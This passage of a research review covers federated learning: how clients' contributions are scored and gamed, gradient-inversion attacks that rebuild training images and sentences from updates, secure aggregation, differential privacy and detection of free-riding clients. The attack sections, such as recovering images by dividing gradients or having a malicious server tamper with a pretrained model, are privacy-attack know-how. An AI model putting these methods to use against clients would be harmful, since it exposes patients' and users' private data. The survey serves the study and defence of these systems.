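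Pejo and colleagues compared two scores, GTG-Shapley and an *angle score*, in a federation of five clients training on small photographs. A client's angle score is higher the more closely its updates point in the same direction as the combined update. Liu and colleagues had earlier warned that scores based on similarity can undervalue clients whose knowledge complements everyone else's.

In the first test, one client had 51% of the data. The angle score gave it 56% of the credit, while GTG-Shapley gave it 19%, about the same as each of the others got. The angle score's result is partly due to plain averaging, which gives that client half the weight, so the combined update is bound to point largely in its direction.

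Switching to either of two rules designed for uneven data shifted the average angle scores by at most 0.1 percentage points. Pejo and colleagues found many of these shifts statistically significant, but the shifts are too small to matter to anyone's reward.

The results of the second test are more worrying. The clients had evenly mixed data, but Pejo and colleagues replaced a growing share of the clients' labels with random ones. The table shows each client's average share of the credit over ten runs.

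| Labels made random | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle score, plain average | 21.5% | 21.3% | 20.6% | 19.3% | 17.3% |
| Angle score, Krum | 18.8% | 19.0% | 19.2% | 21.9% | 21.2% |
| GTG-Shapley, plain average | 20.3% | 19.3% | 19.7% | 21.8% | 18.9% |
| GTG-Shapley, Krum | 19.4% | 19.5% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 20.3% |

With plain averaging, the angle score ranked the clients correctly. With Krum, it scored the two clients with the worst labels highest. GTG-Shapley scored the client with 75% random labels highest under both aggregation rules, although the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so an operator could not have used its scores to find the bad data.

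Pejo and colleagues may have made this harder by shifting and rescaling the scores so that none was negative and the total was 100%. A negative Shapley value would be a direct sign that a client makes the model worse, and this adjustment removes it.

Robust aggregation can also make an attacker look useful. Pejo and colleagues had one client relabel its data and used Zeno, a rule that tests each update on the server's data and averages the best ones. GTG-Shapley gave the attacker 21.0% of the credit, slightly more than any honest client. They attribute this to Zeno having already limited the damage, so the attacker no longer seemed harmful. The angle score ranked the attacker last under every aggregation rule in this test.

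### FedRandom: averaging over rules

If each aggregation rule gives a different score, the operator could average them. *FEDRANDOM* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) proposes a way to get many scores to average. In each round, the server picks one of five aggregation rules at random. It repeats the whole training process, 30 times in the experiments, and averages each client's scores over the runs.

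The paper compares FedRandom with running each of eight rules once and averaging the results. FedRandom's scores varied less between runs in 303 of 324 scenarios, and their average was closer to the assumed correct answer in 275. According to the abstract, FedRandom cut the distance from that answer by more than a third in half the scenarios. But in the paper's table of averages, the cut exceeds a third in only 3 of 36 combinations of dataset and settings, and is typically about 11%.

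The comparison also favours FedRandom because its five rules were the best performers in the 2024 study, while the simple average used eight rules, including Krum, which had done much worse than the rest. Leaving Krum out of the simple average might have achieved some of the same improvement without any randomness.

The experiments again used the size of each client's dataset as the correct measure of its contribution. That is reasonable here because clients differed in how much data they had but not in the mix of classes. It would be a bad standard for a small children's hospital with records that nobody else has. If size were all that mattered, an operator who trusted the clients could use the example counts they already report, without 30 extra rounds of training from start to finish.

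### Can a client manipulate its score?

Pejo and colleagues also designed two attacks on contribution scores. In the first, a client adjusts its update to get the highest possible score. The client needs to know the server's test data and scoring method, and they also let it see the other clients' updates. On census records, the attack raised the client's GTG-Shapley score by an average of 236% when clients had evenly mixed data and 39% when they did not. The client's leave-one-out score rose by a larger percentage because it started close to zero.

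The attack also improved the global model's performance on the test data, so Pejo and colleagues question whether it counts as malicious and argue that the client deserves its higher score. They are too generous if the client has trained on the test set, because a model can learn the test cases without improving for new patients. The operator would have no other data to detect this.

The second attack lowers a competitor's score. It worked with only 1% to 3% of the test data, and was more effective when the clients' data differed, because a client whose data are unlike everyone else's is easier to harm selectively. An unusual hospital would be the easiest target. However, the attacker's own score fell by more than the victim's, and repeating the attack over many rounds worsened the global model enough that an operator would notice.

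A client may be able to manipulate a score using only its own data. Suppose client A in the earlier example joins under two names, with a full copy of its data under each. Three clients now split the credit for the duplicate data and get 10 points each, so A's owner receives 20 points instead of 15, while B receives 10 instead of 15. Joining twice is easier for anonymous phones than for hospitals. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) cites research showing that Shapley-based rewards can similarly encourage participants to split their data, which makes the global model worse.

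### Trajectory Shapley: comparing updates with the server's own

Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, changed what the Shapley value measures. In each round, the server trains a copy of the global model on its own data. It then values a group of clients by how close their average update, $\Delta_S$, is to the server's update, $\Delta_0$:

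$$v(S) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert \Delta_S - \Delta_0 \rVert^2 / \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert^2}$$

A group whose update matches the server's has a value of 1. An empty group has an update of zero and a value of 1/2. The server estimates each client's Shapley value for the round and adds it to the client's total from earlier rounds. It then uses the total as the client's weight, or zero if the total is negative.

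Suppose the server's update is (3, 4). A client that reverses it and sends (−3, −4) has a value of 1/5 on its own, below the empty group's 1/2. An honest client whose data train the model to do something different might send (4, −3), at right angles to the server's update. Its value is 1/3, also below 1/2, so it too would get a negative score if it were the only client in the round.

The experiments used small photographs and 100 clients. In one test, 50 clients had evenly mixed data, 30 had very skewed data (an alpha of 0.1) and 20 had systematically wrong labels. The server held 500 labelled photographs. By the end of training, every malicious client had a weight of zero, including when half the clients were malicious. The method also reached higher final accuracy than plain averaging, leave-one-out and a score based on angles.

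Many of the honest clients with skewed data also got a weight of zero. Kuznetsov and Wang regard this as a consequence of measuring usefulness, since other skewed clients kept substantial weights. But the reference update comes from 500 photographs, and a client can be useful for cases that those photographs hardly cover. Leave-one-out kept most of the honest skewed clients, but it gave the malicious ones small weights instead of zero. An operator who worries more about losing rare data than about a few bad labels might prefer leave-one-out.

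Adding up a client's scores over rounds reduces the effect of a single unlucky round, but a client that joins twice as many rounds with equally good updates gets about twice the weight.

### Scores for more than accuracy

Accuracy is only one thing an operator may want from a model. Pejo scored clients by their effect on four properties of the global model:

- **Performance** is ordinary accuracy.
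- **Fairness** is high if the model gives a certain answer about equally often for two groups of people, such as men and women.
- **Reliability** is the share of answers that stay the same when random noise is added to the inputs.
- **Resilience** is the share of correct answers that survive small changes designed to fool the model.

He calculated leave-one-out and GTG-Shapley scores for federations of 4 and 20 clients. For GTG-Shapley on non-IID data, the table shows how closely the clients' ranking by accuracy matched their other rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

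| | Fairness | Reliability | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, 4 clients | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Photographs, 4 clients | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Film reviews, 4 clients | – | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Census records, 20 clients | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Photographs, 20 clients | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Film reviews, 20 clients | – | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Pejo concludes that the properties are largely independent, so a reward based on accuracy may penalise clients that make the model more trustworthy. In the results with four clients that held photographs, the properties seemed to conflict. The model's reliability and resilience fell sharply as its accuracy rose, so clients that improved accuracy tended to hurt the other two.

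The correlations near zero with 20 clients could also be due to random error. Two sets of scores that are mostly random error will be unrelated, and Pejo reports that most of the scores varied a lot. Some scores must contain more than random error, because with four clients the reliability and resilience scores agreed fairly well, with correlations above 0.5. The study would be more convincing if it had shown that each ranking stayed the same when the training was repeated.

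### What the fairness axioms leave open

The main argument for the Shapley value is mathematical. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) sets out the four conditions, or axioms, that Shapley used:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the total value.
- **Symmetry:** two clients that add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- **Null player:** a client that never adds anything gets zero.
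- **Linearity:** if the value is a weighted sum of two measures, so is each client's score.

Shapley proved that only one method meets all four conditions. Leave-one-out fails the first, since its scores in the example add up to 10 instead of 40. These conditions are attractive for clients that have to agree on how to share a payment, and linearity lets a server add up scores from separate rounds. However, the guarantee covers only exact values, and the sampling methods approximate them.

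The axioms also take the value function as given. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) notes that the Shapley value depends only on that function. In a federation, somebody has to choose the test set and the measure that define this function, and the axioms don't determine either choice.

A client's score can depend heavily on the mix of test cases and the measure of value. The client with many rare cases, described in the second section, has a leave-one-out score of −1.8 points when value is overall accuracy and 5% of the test cases are rare. The score is +4.8 points if 20% are rare, and +40 points if value is instead accuracy on the worse-served group. Shapley values would depend on these choices in the same way.

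Experiments show that even similar performance measures can rank individual training examples differently. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley values using accuracy and then using the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.95 on breast cancer records but −0.47 on credit records, where examples that ranked high by one measure tended to rank low by the other. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue that people can exploit the choice of measure to assign more value to the data they favour, and that whoever chooses the measure should have to justify it.

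Leave-one-out depends on the same choice, so this objection is not a reason to prefer it. A federation can also make the choice by agreement. Hospitals could decide together which patients the model is for, build a test set with the right share of rare cases, and write the measure into a contract. They would need to do this before training starts, because once the scores are known, each hospital can see which measure would earn it the most money.

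## What can still be seen when updates are encrypted or blurred?

Nearly every tool described so far needs the server to read each client's update or run each client's model. But an update can reveal the data that produced it, so a server that reads individual updates is itself a privacy risk. Many federations therefore hide individual updates from the server or add noise to them, which removes much of the information these tools need.

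### Rebuilding training data from an update

The simplest leak occurs in a network whose first layer connects every input to every neuron. Suppose an image has two pixels, 0.2 and 0.8, and is the only one in its batch that activates a certain neuron. The gradient (the adjustment that training calculates) for each of the neuron's two weights is then the matching pixel value times some number. The gradient for the neuron's bias, a constant added to its sum, is that same number. A server that receives 0.1 and 0.4 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias can divide the first two by the third and recover the image exactly.

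*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extended this by using each recovered image to recover others. Once the server has recovered an image, it can calculate that image's part of the gradient and subtract it. This leaves some other neurons with only one image, which the server recovers by the same division. A server that followed the rules and only read what it received recovered 94.7% of the photographs in a batch of 128, but 17.5% in a batch of 256. A malicious server that adjusted the model beforehand recovered more than 90% of the images in batches of several hundred on many datasets.

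Atypical images were recovered first, because they activate neurons that few other images activate. Inspection may therefore pose the greatest privacy risk to the clients whose data an operator most wants to understand.

These results come from freshly initialised two-layer networks and updates from a single training step. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tested a different attack on modern image models, in which the server starts with a guess at the client's images and adjusts it until its gradient matches the client's. Most standard models resisted, even when the client had trained on only one image. Adding a second image defeated the attack on the most vulnerable standard model for large photographs. But Valadi and colleagues warn that many medical projects use small networks and low-resolution images,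 much like the set-ups that did leak.

Updates can still expose clients' data when clients fine-tune only a small adapter. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) had a malicious server tamper with the pretrained model before clients downloaded it, and recovered text and images from the clients' LoRA updates. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that clients can detect such tampering by running a statistical check on the model before they train.

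In a pilot, two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The country's privacy authority concluded that an attacker might extract sensitive information from the local models, and the pilot ended without an extension. According to Valadi and colleagues, Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that someone assesses the specific risks.

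### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. In the standard version, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If $x_i$ is client $i$'s update and $m_{ij}$ is the mask it shares with client $j$, the client sends

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ij}$$

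Suppose three clients have updates of 3, 5 and 100.

| | Client A | Client B | Client C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 3 | 5 | 100 | 108 |
| Mask shared by A and B | +20 | −20 | | 0 |
| Mask shared by A and C | +7 | | −7 | 0 |
| Mask shared by B and C | | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Number sent to the server | 30 | 35 | 43 | 108 |

The server learns that the updates add up to 108, but three updates of 36 would give the same sum. They would also give the same three messages if the masks were 0, −6 and −1, so the server cannot tell from the messages that client C is unusual. Real protocols mask every parameter, using whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit so that every masked value is equally likely.

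The protection depends on how many clients keep their own updates secret. If A and B reveal theirs to the server, it can subtract 3 and 5 from 108, leaving 100 as the total from everyone else. In a federation of two, such as the Danish and Norwegian cancer registries, each client can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

When a client drops out, the masks it shares with other clients no longer cancel. Clients therefore split the secrets behind their masks among other clients, so that the server can collect enough pieces to remove the leftover masks. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) describes a version in which each client also adds a mask of its own. The server may recover either that mask or the key to the client's shared masks, but never both, because having both could expose the update.

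If every pair of clients needs a mask, the work grows quickly, since a thousand clients form 499,500 pairs. Newer protocols give each client only a few partners, or have a small committee of clients add up the updates. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its committee method would be 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier protocol for 100,000 phones that each send 100,000 parameters.

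### Which monitoring tools stop working?

The effect on a tool depends on what it needs from the client.

| What the tool needs | Examples | Under secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Each client's update | Krum, median, trimmed mean, FLTrust, FLDetector, GTG-Shapley | Does not work in its ordinary form |
| Each client's model | VADAF, FedDebug, TraceFL, behavioural planes, FedGreed | Does not work in its ordinary form |
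| Numbers that clients report | Loss trends, response times, scores at each hospital | Works, but the server cannot check the reports against a client's model |
| Only the global model | Tests on the server's own examples | Works, but does not identify a client |

HetVis also works when updates are encrypted or blurred, because an analyst at a hospital already has the global model and the hospital's own data. The method that exposed Site 48 still works too, as long as each hospital tests the global model on its own patients and reports the score honestly.

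Losing the robust rules matters most for security. Aramoon, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta Federated Learning* that an attacker can submit any value without the server noticing that it is abnormal. Rajabi and Toorani say they do not claim protection against poisoning or backdoors. Clients in their system limit the size of their own updates before masking them, but a dishonest client could skip that step.

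In *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026) say it is unclear whether the median, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum can work with existing secure aggregation, which mainly supports sums. They favour homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The server adds the encrypted updates, and the clients decrypt the result together. The server then doesn't need to see even the global model, in which case only the clients could test it.

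### The sum can leak too

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary participant can recover other clients' sentences from the sum of the updates, even when the individual updates are hidden. The attacker takes the difference between the global models before and after a round and subtracts its own contribution. It then uses the language model to propose sentences, checks whether each one's gradient is present in the remainder, subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences, and searches again.

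The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences word for word. In one test, four clients held 32 short sentences each, and the attacker recovered 100 of the 128. The attack recovered less when the summed update covered more text, and it works fully only on language models with a particular internal layout. Limiting the size of the gradients made no difference in that test, but every level of random noise tried reduced recovery to zero.

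### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on one participant. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two federations that differ only in whether a certain client takes part. A training method $\mathcal{A}$ is differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

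A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible, a result that has a 10% chance when the client is left out has at most a 27% chance when the client is included.

Updates are usually blurred in two steps. First, the server or the client *clips* each update, shrinking it if it exceeds a size limit. With a limit of 10, updates of 3, 5 and 100 become 3, 5 and 10. The second step adds random noise, so the sum might be 14 or 23 instead of 18.

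Clipping limits attackers' influence without identifying them. Aramoon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which clipping and noise worked against some backdoors. But clipping also limits the influence of honest clients with unusual data. If the three hospitals from the first section clip their updates at 1 day, Hospital A's updates are no longer large enough to balance Hospital C's, and the model settles at about 4.9 days instead of the correct 5.2.

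How noise affects monitoring depends on who adds it. If the server adds it after combining the updates, every tool still works, but the clients have to trust the server with their unprotected updates. If each client adds noise before sending, the server can inspect only blurred updates. Suppose two hospitals' true updates differ by 2 and each adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. The server would need to average about 200 rounds before the difference was twice as large as the typical error, and every extra round weakens the hospitals' privacy. The noise affects the shared model much less, because averaging 100 clients reduces its standard deviation to 1.

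Clients can also combine the two protections by each adding a little noise to their update before secure aggregation. The server then sees only the sum, which contains enough noise to protect everyone.

Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL with noise added to the models' weights, on a task that sorts texts by topic. TraceFL succeeded 100% of the time at three noise settings, although the strongest noise reduced the global model's accuracy to 88.8%, compared with 97.4% and 97.9% at the other two. This suggests that TraceFL can still work with moderate noise. But a trace again counted as correct if the top-ranked client had any examples with the predicted label. The paper also reports the amount of noise but not $\varepsilon$, so we can't tell how much privacy the clients received. TraceFL still needs every client's weights, which secure aggregation would hide.

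### Looking at smaller sums

An operator can recover some detail by collecting several sums instead of one. Aramoon and colleagues divide each round's clients into groups, run secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group sums. Suppose nine clients form three groups with sums of 12, 13 and 108. The server can discard the last group without seeing any client's update. Group sums also vary less than single updates, so an abnormal sum is easier to spot.

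When the server discards a group, it loses the honest clients' updates along with the bad one. If the updates were 3, 5 and 100, it loses the 3 and the 5. It also cannot distinguish a group with one extreme update from a group with three fairly large ones.

Overlapping groups give the server more information, but can easily expose individual updates. If the server learns that the updates from A and B add up to 8, those from A and C to 103, and those from B and C to 105, it can work out all three. A method called FedGT uses overlapping groups to find malicious clients, but *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) objects that this weakens the protection of secure aggregation. Another method, Quality Inference, relies on different clients taking part in different rounds, so it does not suit a group of hospitals that all take part in every round.

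### Scoring clients without seeing their updates

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues use the fact that a client has more information than the server. Both have the global model before the round, $M_0$, and after it, $M$, but client $i$ also has its own update, $U_i$. It can therefore compute the model it would have produced alone, $M_0 + U_i$, and the one the others would have produced without it, $M - U_i$.

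Their first score, *Fair-Private*, averages the client's benefit when it joins last and when it joins first:

$$\alpha_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(M) - v(M - U_i)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(M_0 + U_i) - v(M_0)\bigr]$$

The server then rescales the scores so that they add up to the value of the global model. In the earlier example, A and B hold duplicate data worth 30 points and C adds 10. A adds nothing if it joins last and 30 points if it joins first, so it scores 15. B also scores 15, and C scores 10. These scores happen to equal the Shapley values.

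Each client calculates its own Fair-Private score, so it can falsely report a better one. The second score, *Everybody-Else*, relies on the other clients' reports. Client B reports how much better the full model is than B's model alone, and how much the others achieve without B. The server splits the credit equally between A and C, and does the same with every client's report. The final scores for A, B and C are 13.75, 13.75 and 12.5.

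The second score therefore understates the differences between clients and can reward a useless one. In an example from the paper, a client that adds nothing to any group receives a quarter of the credit.

It also lets a client cheat by submitting a false report that lowers the others' scores, as Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Because the scores must add up to a fixed total, this raises the client's own score. Suppose A claims that its model alone is as good as the full one and that the others achieve nothing without it. After rescaling, A's score rises from 13.75 to 20, while B's falls to 10.9 and C's to 9.1. The researchers suggest using a median of the reports or looking for abnormal ones.

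The experiments measured how closely each score's ranking of nine clients matched their ranking by Shapley values estimated from individual updates. The table shows the correlations at a Dirichlet alpha of 0.5.

| Images | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Brain scans | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Tissue samples | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
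| Small photographs | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With 15 clients, both new scores still reached 0.84 to 0.87, while leave-one-out fell to between 0.43 and 0.68. These are good results for methods that need only a few model tests per client. However, both methods depend on honest reports, and every client must have the shared test set, so any client could train on it.

Both scores also ranked a client with false labels last more often than leave-one-out did. The honest clients in that test had evenly mixed data, so the test does not show whether a children's hospital would have ranked below the attacker.

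### Proofs about hidden updates

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A client can use one to prove that its hidden update is no larger than 10. The client with an update of 100 could not produce a valid proof, so the server would leave out its update.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) combines such proofs with secure aggregation so that bad clients cannot block the calculation. Its protocol needs three exchanges between server and clients, while an earlier one with the same guarantee needs 9 to 13 for a thousand clients, but each client does about 1.6 times as much computing. The privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the rules.

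The proof shows that an update is within the limit, but not that it is honest. An attacker can pass by sending exactly 10, or by reversing an update of 5 and sending −5. A hospital with wrong labels can also pass, while a hospital with rare cases may fail because it needs an update larger than the limit.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) adds protection against a client that submits several updates under different names. Each client signs a locked record of its update with a signature that can link repeated submissions without revealing who made them.

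Other proofs can cover more than size. In *ByzSFL* (2025), each client calculates the weight that FLTrust would give its update and proves the calculation is correct. This lets the server use FLTrust without seeing the update, but the proof cannot make up for gaps in FLTrust's trusted dataset.

### Checks on other clients' data

Clients often have real labelled data, which the server lacks. *SLVR* (2025) uses this data through *multi-party computation*, where several computers each hold a piece of the data that looks meaningless on its own and calculate a result together. The computers first compare the size of each update with a multiple of the median size, then test the client's model on other clients' validation data and compare its accuracy with that of the previous global model. None of the computers sees the update or the validation data.

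This can catch a harmful update of normal size, which a size limit would miss. It also takes a lot of computation, because the computers must run a hidden model on hidden data for many pairs of clients. Clients must also trust that the computers do not pool their pieces. Ma and colleagues doubt that companies will arrange this, since they would have to isolate their own servers from one another or pay outsiders to run some of them.

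The other clients may also have the wrong data for the test. Clients that see only common cases would report a four-point loss for the client with many rare cases, described in the second section, but would not detect its benefit.

### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner should not be able to read. It can send clients a signed statement of which program it is running. Clients check the statement and encrypt their updates so that only that program can decrypt them.

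The program inside the chip could run Krum, the Shields or almost any other automatic test from the earlier sections. Given updates of 3, 5 and 100, it could reject the 100 and release only the sum of the other two, 8. This usually takes much less computation than proofs or multi-party computation, but clients have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware, for example by measuring its timing or power use.

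The operator sees only the program's decision, not the evidence for it. If the program reports that it excluded client C, the operator still does not know whether C has wrong labels or rare patients. A more detailed report would help, but could reveal the hidden data. If the program released both the sum with C (108) and the sum without it (8), the operator could subtract one from the other and recover C's update. The program's test can also make mistakes, and nobody outside can inspect the rejected updates to find them.

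### What phone operators do

Large phone systems mostly do not inspect individual clients. Bonawitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that secure aggregation in Google's system took too many resources to run on more than hundreds of phones at a time. The system could therefore run the protocol on separate groups and then add the group sums in the ordinary way. Aramoon and colleagues later proposed a similar arrangement for catching attackers, whereas Google's purpose was to save resources.

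A 2024 review by Daly and colleagues described production systems at Google, Apple and Meta that had reached millions of devices, with meaningful differential privacy guarantees. It noted that outsiders still could not easily verify that the server applies the promised protection, and proposed trusted hardware as a way forward. In 2025, Ma and colleagues still described a single server as the usual arrangement, which leaves little room for methods that need several independent servers.

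The operator of such a system can test the global model and read technical logs, but has almost no way to discover that one phone's photos are mislabeled. In a system with five hospitals, the same protections could hide a much more serious fault.

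## How does being monitored change what clients do?

Clients such as hospitals and companies can change what they do once they learn what the operator measures and rewards. A competitor may want the shared model without doing its share of the work, or may care more about its own score than about the model. Most of the methods described so far treat a client's behaviour as fixed, and the operator tries to find out whether the client is honest, faulty or malicious.

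For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on federations of organisations. The interviewees described difficulties such as getting clients to contribute fairly, persuading them to join, and establishing trust between them. Federations mostly handle trust through a central coordinator and legal contracts, but a contract cannot show whether a client did the training it agreed to.

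### Free-riding

*Free-riding* means benefiting from the global model while contributing little or nothing to it. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists a lack of data, privacy concerns and too little computing power among the reasons clients free-ride. According to *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025), training usually still succeeds when some clients do this, but the model is worse and it is unfair to the clients that contribute.

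A client doesn't need bad intentions to end up free-riding. Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *FACT or Fiction*, assume that each client weighs the model's errors against the cost of its own data:

$$\ell(m) = \frac{K}{m + M} + c\,m$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples the client uses, $M$ is the number everyone else uses, $c$ is the cost per example, and $K$ sets how much the model gains from more data. The client does best with $m = \sqrt{K/c} - M$, or $m = 0$ if that number is negative.

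Suppose $\sqrt{K/c}$ is 1,000 for each of five hospitals. A hospital training alone would label 1,000 scans. If the others supply 400, it does best to label 600, and if they supply 1,000 or more, it does best to label none. When every hospital reasons this way, the federation has 1,000 scans in total, whereas the five would have labelled 5,000 if they had trained separately.

Bornstein and colleagues propose a penalty for any client that uses a different amount of data from what it would have used alone. The server calculates that amount from the costs clients report, so a client could exaggerate its costs to get a lower target. A second set of payments, between clients, makes it in each client's interest to report its true costs. The proof assumes that clients have IID data and do not collude. The penalty also depends on how many examples a client uses, and the server in an ordinary federation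 has to trust the client's report of that number.

### Clients that stop training partway

A client may train honestly at first and stop later, for example because its budget is cut. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, tested an earlier detector on such clients. Each client submits a record of which parameters changed most during training, and the detector adds up the records over rounds. A few honest rounds at the start can therefore hide later dishonest ones.

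Nakamura had 30% of the clients stop training after two rounds. On handwritten digits, the detector's F1 score was between 0.17 and 0.41. F1 is 1 if a detector flags every free-rider and nobody else, and falls as it misses free-riders or flags other clients. The detector did much better in some tests on other data.

Nakamura's own method judges each round separately. With one free-rider among ten clients, its average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. The exception, which used skewed data from income records, averaged 0.86. In one of its five runs, an honest client's record happened to look like a free-rider's.

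### Metric gaming

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) centers on metric gaming, which means raising the measured score without raising the model's real value. In the paper's model of a round, each client decides whether to take part, how to train and what to report. The server combines the updates, runs its tests, and then assigns rewards, audits and penalties.

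The operator sees test results, such as the global model's score, scores for particular clients or groups, and results on hidden tests, but not what the clients did to produce them. The clients see the results the operator discloses, and those are the ones they have a reason to improve.

To measure how open a system is to gaming, Kim and colleagues consider every change a client could make to its behaviour. If the change raises the measured score by $\Delta M$ and the model's real value by $\Delta W$, they calculate

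$$\frac{[\Delta M]_+}{[\Delta W]_+ + \varepsilon}$$

The plus signs mean that a negative number counts as zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The system's *manipulability* is the highest ratio any client could reach.

Suppose both quantities are in percentage points and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. A client that adds useful data and raises both by 2 points has a ratio of 2/2.1, or about 0.95. A client that raises the score by 4 points without changing the real value has a ratio of 40. The ratio would still be 40 if the client also lowered the real value by 5 points, so the index doesn't distinguish harmless from harmful gaming.

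A second measure, the *price of gaming*, fills that gap. It is the share of the model's real value lost to gaming. If the model would be worth 90 with honest clients but is worth 81 with clients that game the system, the price of gaming is 10%.

### A score that improves while the model gets worse

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas with 30 clients that learned to recognise ten types of clothing. The public test covered only five types, and the real value was defined as accuracy on the other five. In one run, 30% of the clients trained for the public test and neglected the other five types.

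| | All clients honest | 30% gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Public test (five types) | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| Hidden test (the other five types) | 89.8% | 86.2% |
| All ten types | 87.7% | 88.8% |

An operator with only the public test would have seen a gain of more than ten points. Some of that gain was real, since accuracy on the first five types also rose by about six points on the hidden test, assuming that test had equal numbers of each type. The rest came from fitting the public test.

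Whether these clients did harm depends on what the model is for, as it did for the client with many rare cases in the second section. They lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on the types that Kim and colleagues chose to care about, a price of gaming of 4%, but raised accuracy over all ten types by 1.1 points.

The price of gaming also depends on the baseline used for comparison. In another experiment, on handwritten characters, the global model with one defence identified 38% of letters correctly without attackers and 50% with them. The price of gaming was therefore negative, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the baseline without attackers was poor, possibly because the defence was suppressing honest updates.

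### Hidden tests, audits and penalties

For monitoring, Kim and colleagues recommend that the operator mix public tests with hidden or randomly changing ones. The operator can also publish results late or in broad bands instead of exact scores. The researchers also recommend testing for groups of clients that behave oddly in the same way.

The operator should also audit some clients. It picks them one at a time, each time choosing the client whose audit would reduce gaming most given those already picked, until the budget runs out. If each extra audit adds less than the one before, this achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction. However, the operator has to estimate in advance how much each audit would reduce gaming.

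In an experiment, Kim and colleagues audited only some clients to estimate the harm from each of six patterns of gaming. When they audited a quarter of the clients, their estimates put the patterns in almost the correct order, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.77 when they audited either a tenth or half. With only six patterns, a few swaps in the ranking explain the difference, so this is not evidence that auditing fewer clients works better.

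Penalties should be strong enough to make gaming unprofitable but not so strong that they discourage useful cooperation, such as sharing data. Kim and colleagues try to prove that a suitable range exists, but their proof doesn't rule out an empty range, in which case every penalty would be either too weak or too strong.

Another simulation let clients leave the federation. With 30% of clients gaming, the real value fell from 0.95 to 0.33, the measured score from 0.95 to 0.36, and participation from 95% to 64%. An operator would surely notice a score that had fallen by more than half, although the paper says the visible indicators still looked healthy.

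In this simulation, making penalties five times as strong raised the real value slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34, and hardly affected participation. Raising only the weight on hidden tests, from zero to 80%, made the measured score more accurate, and the gap between it and the real value shrank from 0.058 to 0.011. But participation fell from 67% to 60%, and the model got worse, with the real value falling from 0.34 to 0.31.

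### Paying clients for agreement

Hidden tests need trusted data, which many operators don't have. The payment rule in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, from May 2026, compares clients' reports with one another instead:

1. Every client uses its trained model to label the same inputs. Nobody needs to know the right labels.
2. The server pairs the client with another one at random.
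3. It picks an input and pays the client 1 if the two labels match.
4. It then picks a different input for each client and takes 1 away if those two labels match.

The last step removes the reward for matching by chance. A client that labels every scan "benign" without looking matches its partner equally often in steps 3 and 4, so it earns nothing on average. An honest client earns money because two good models agree more often on the same scan than on different ones.

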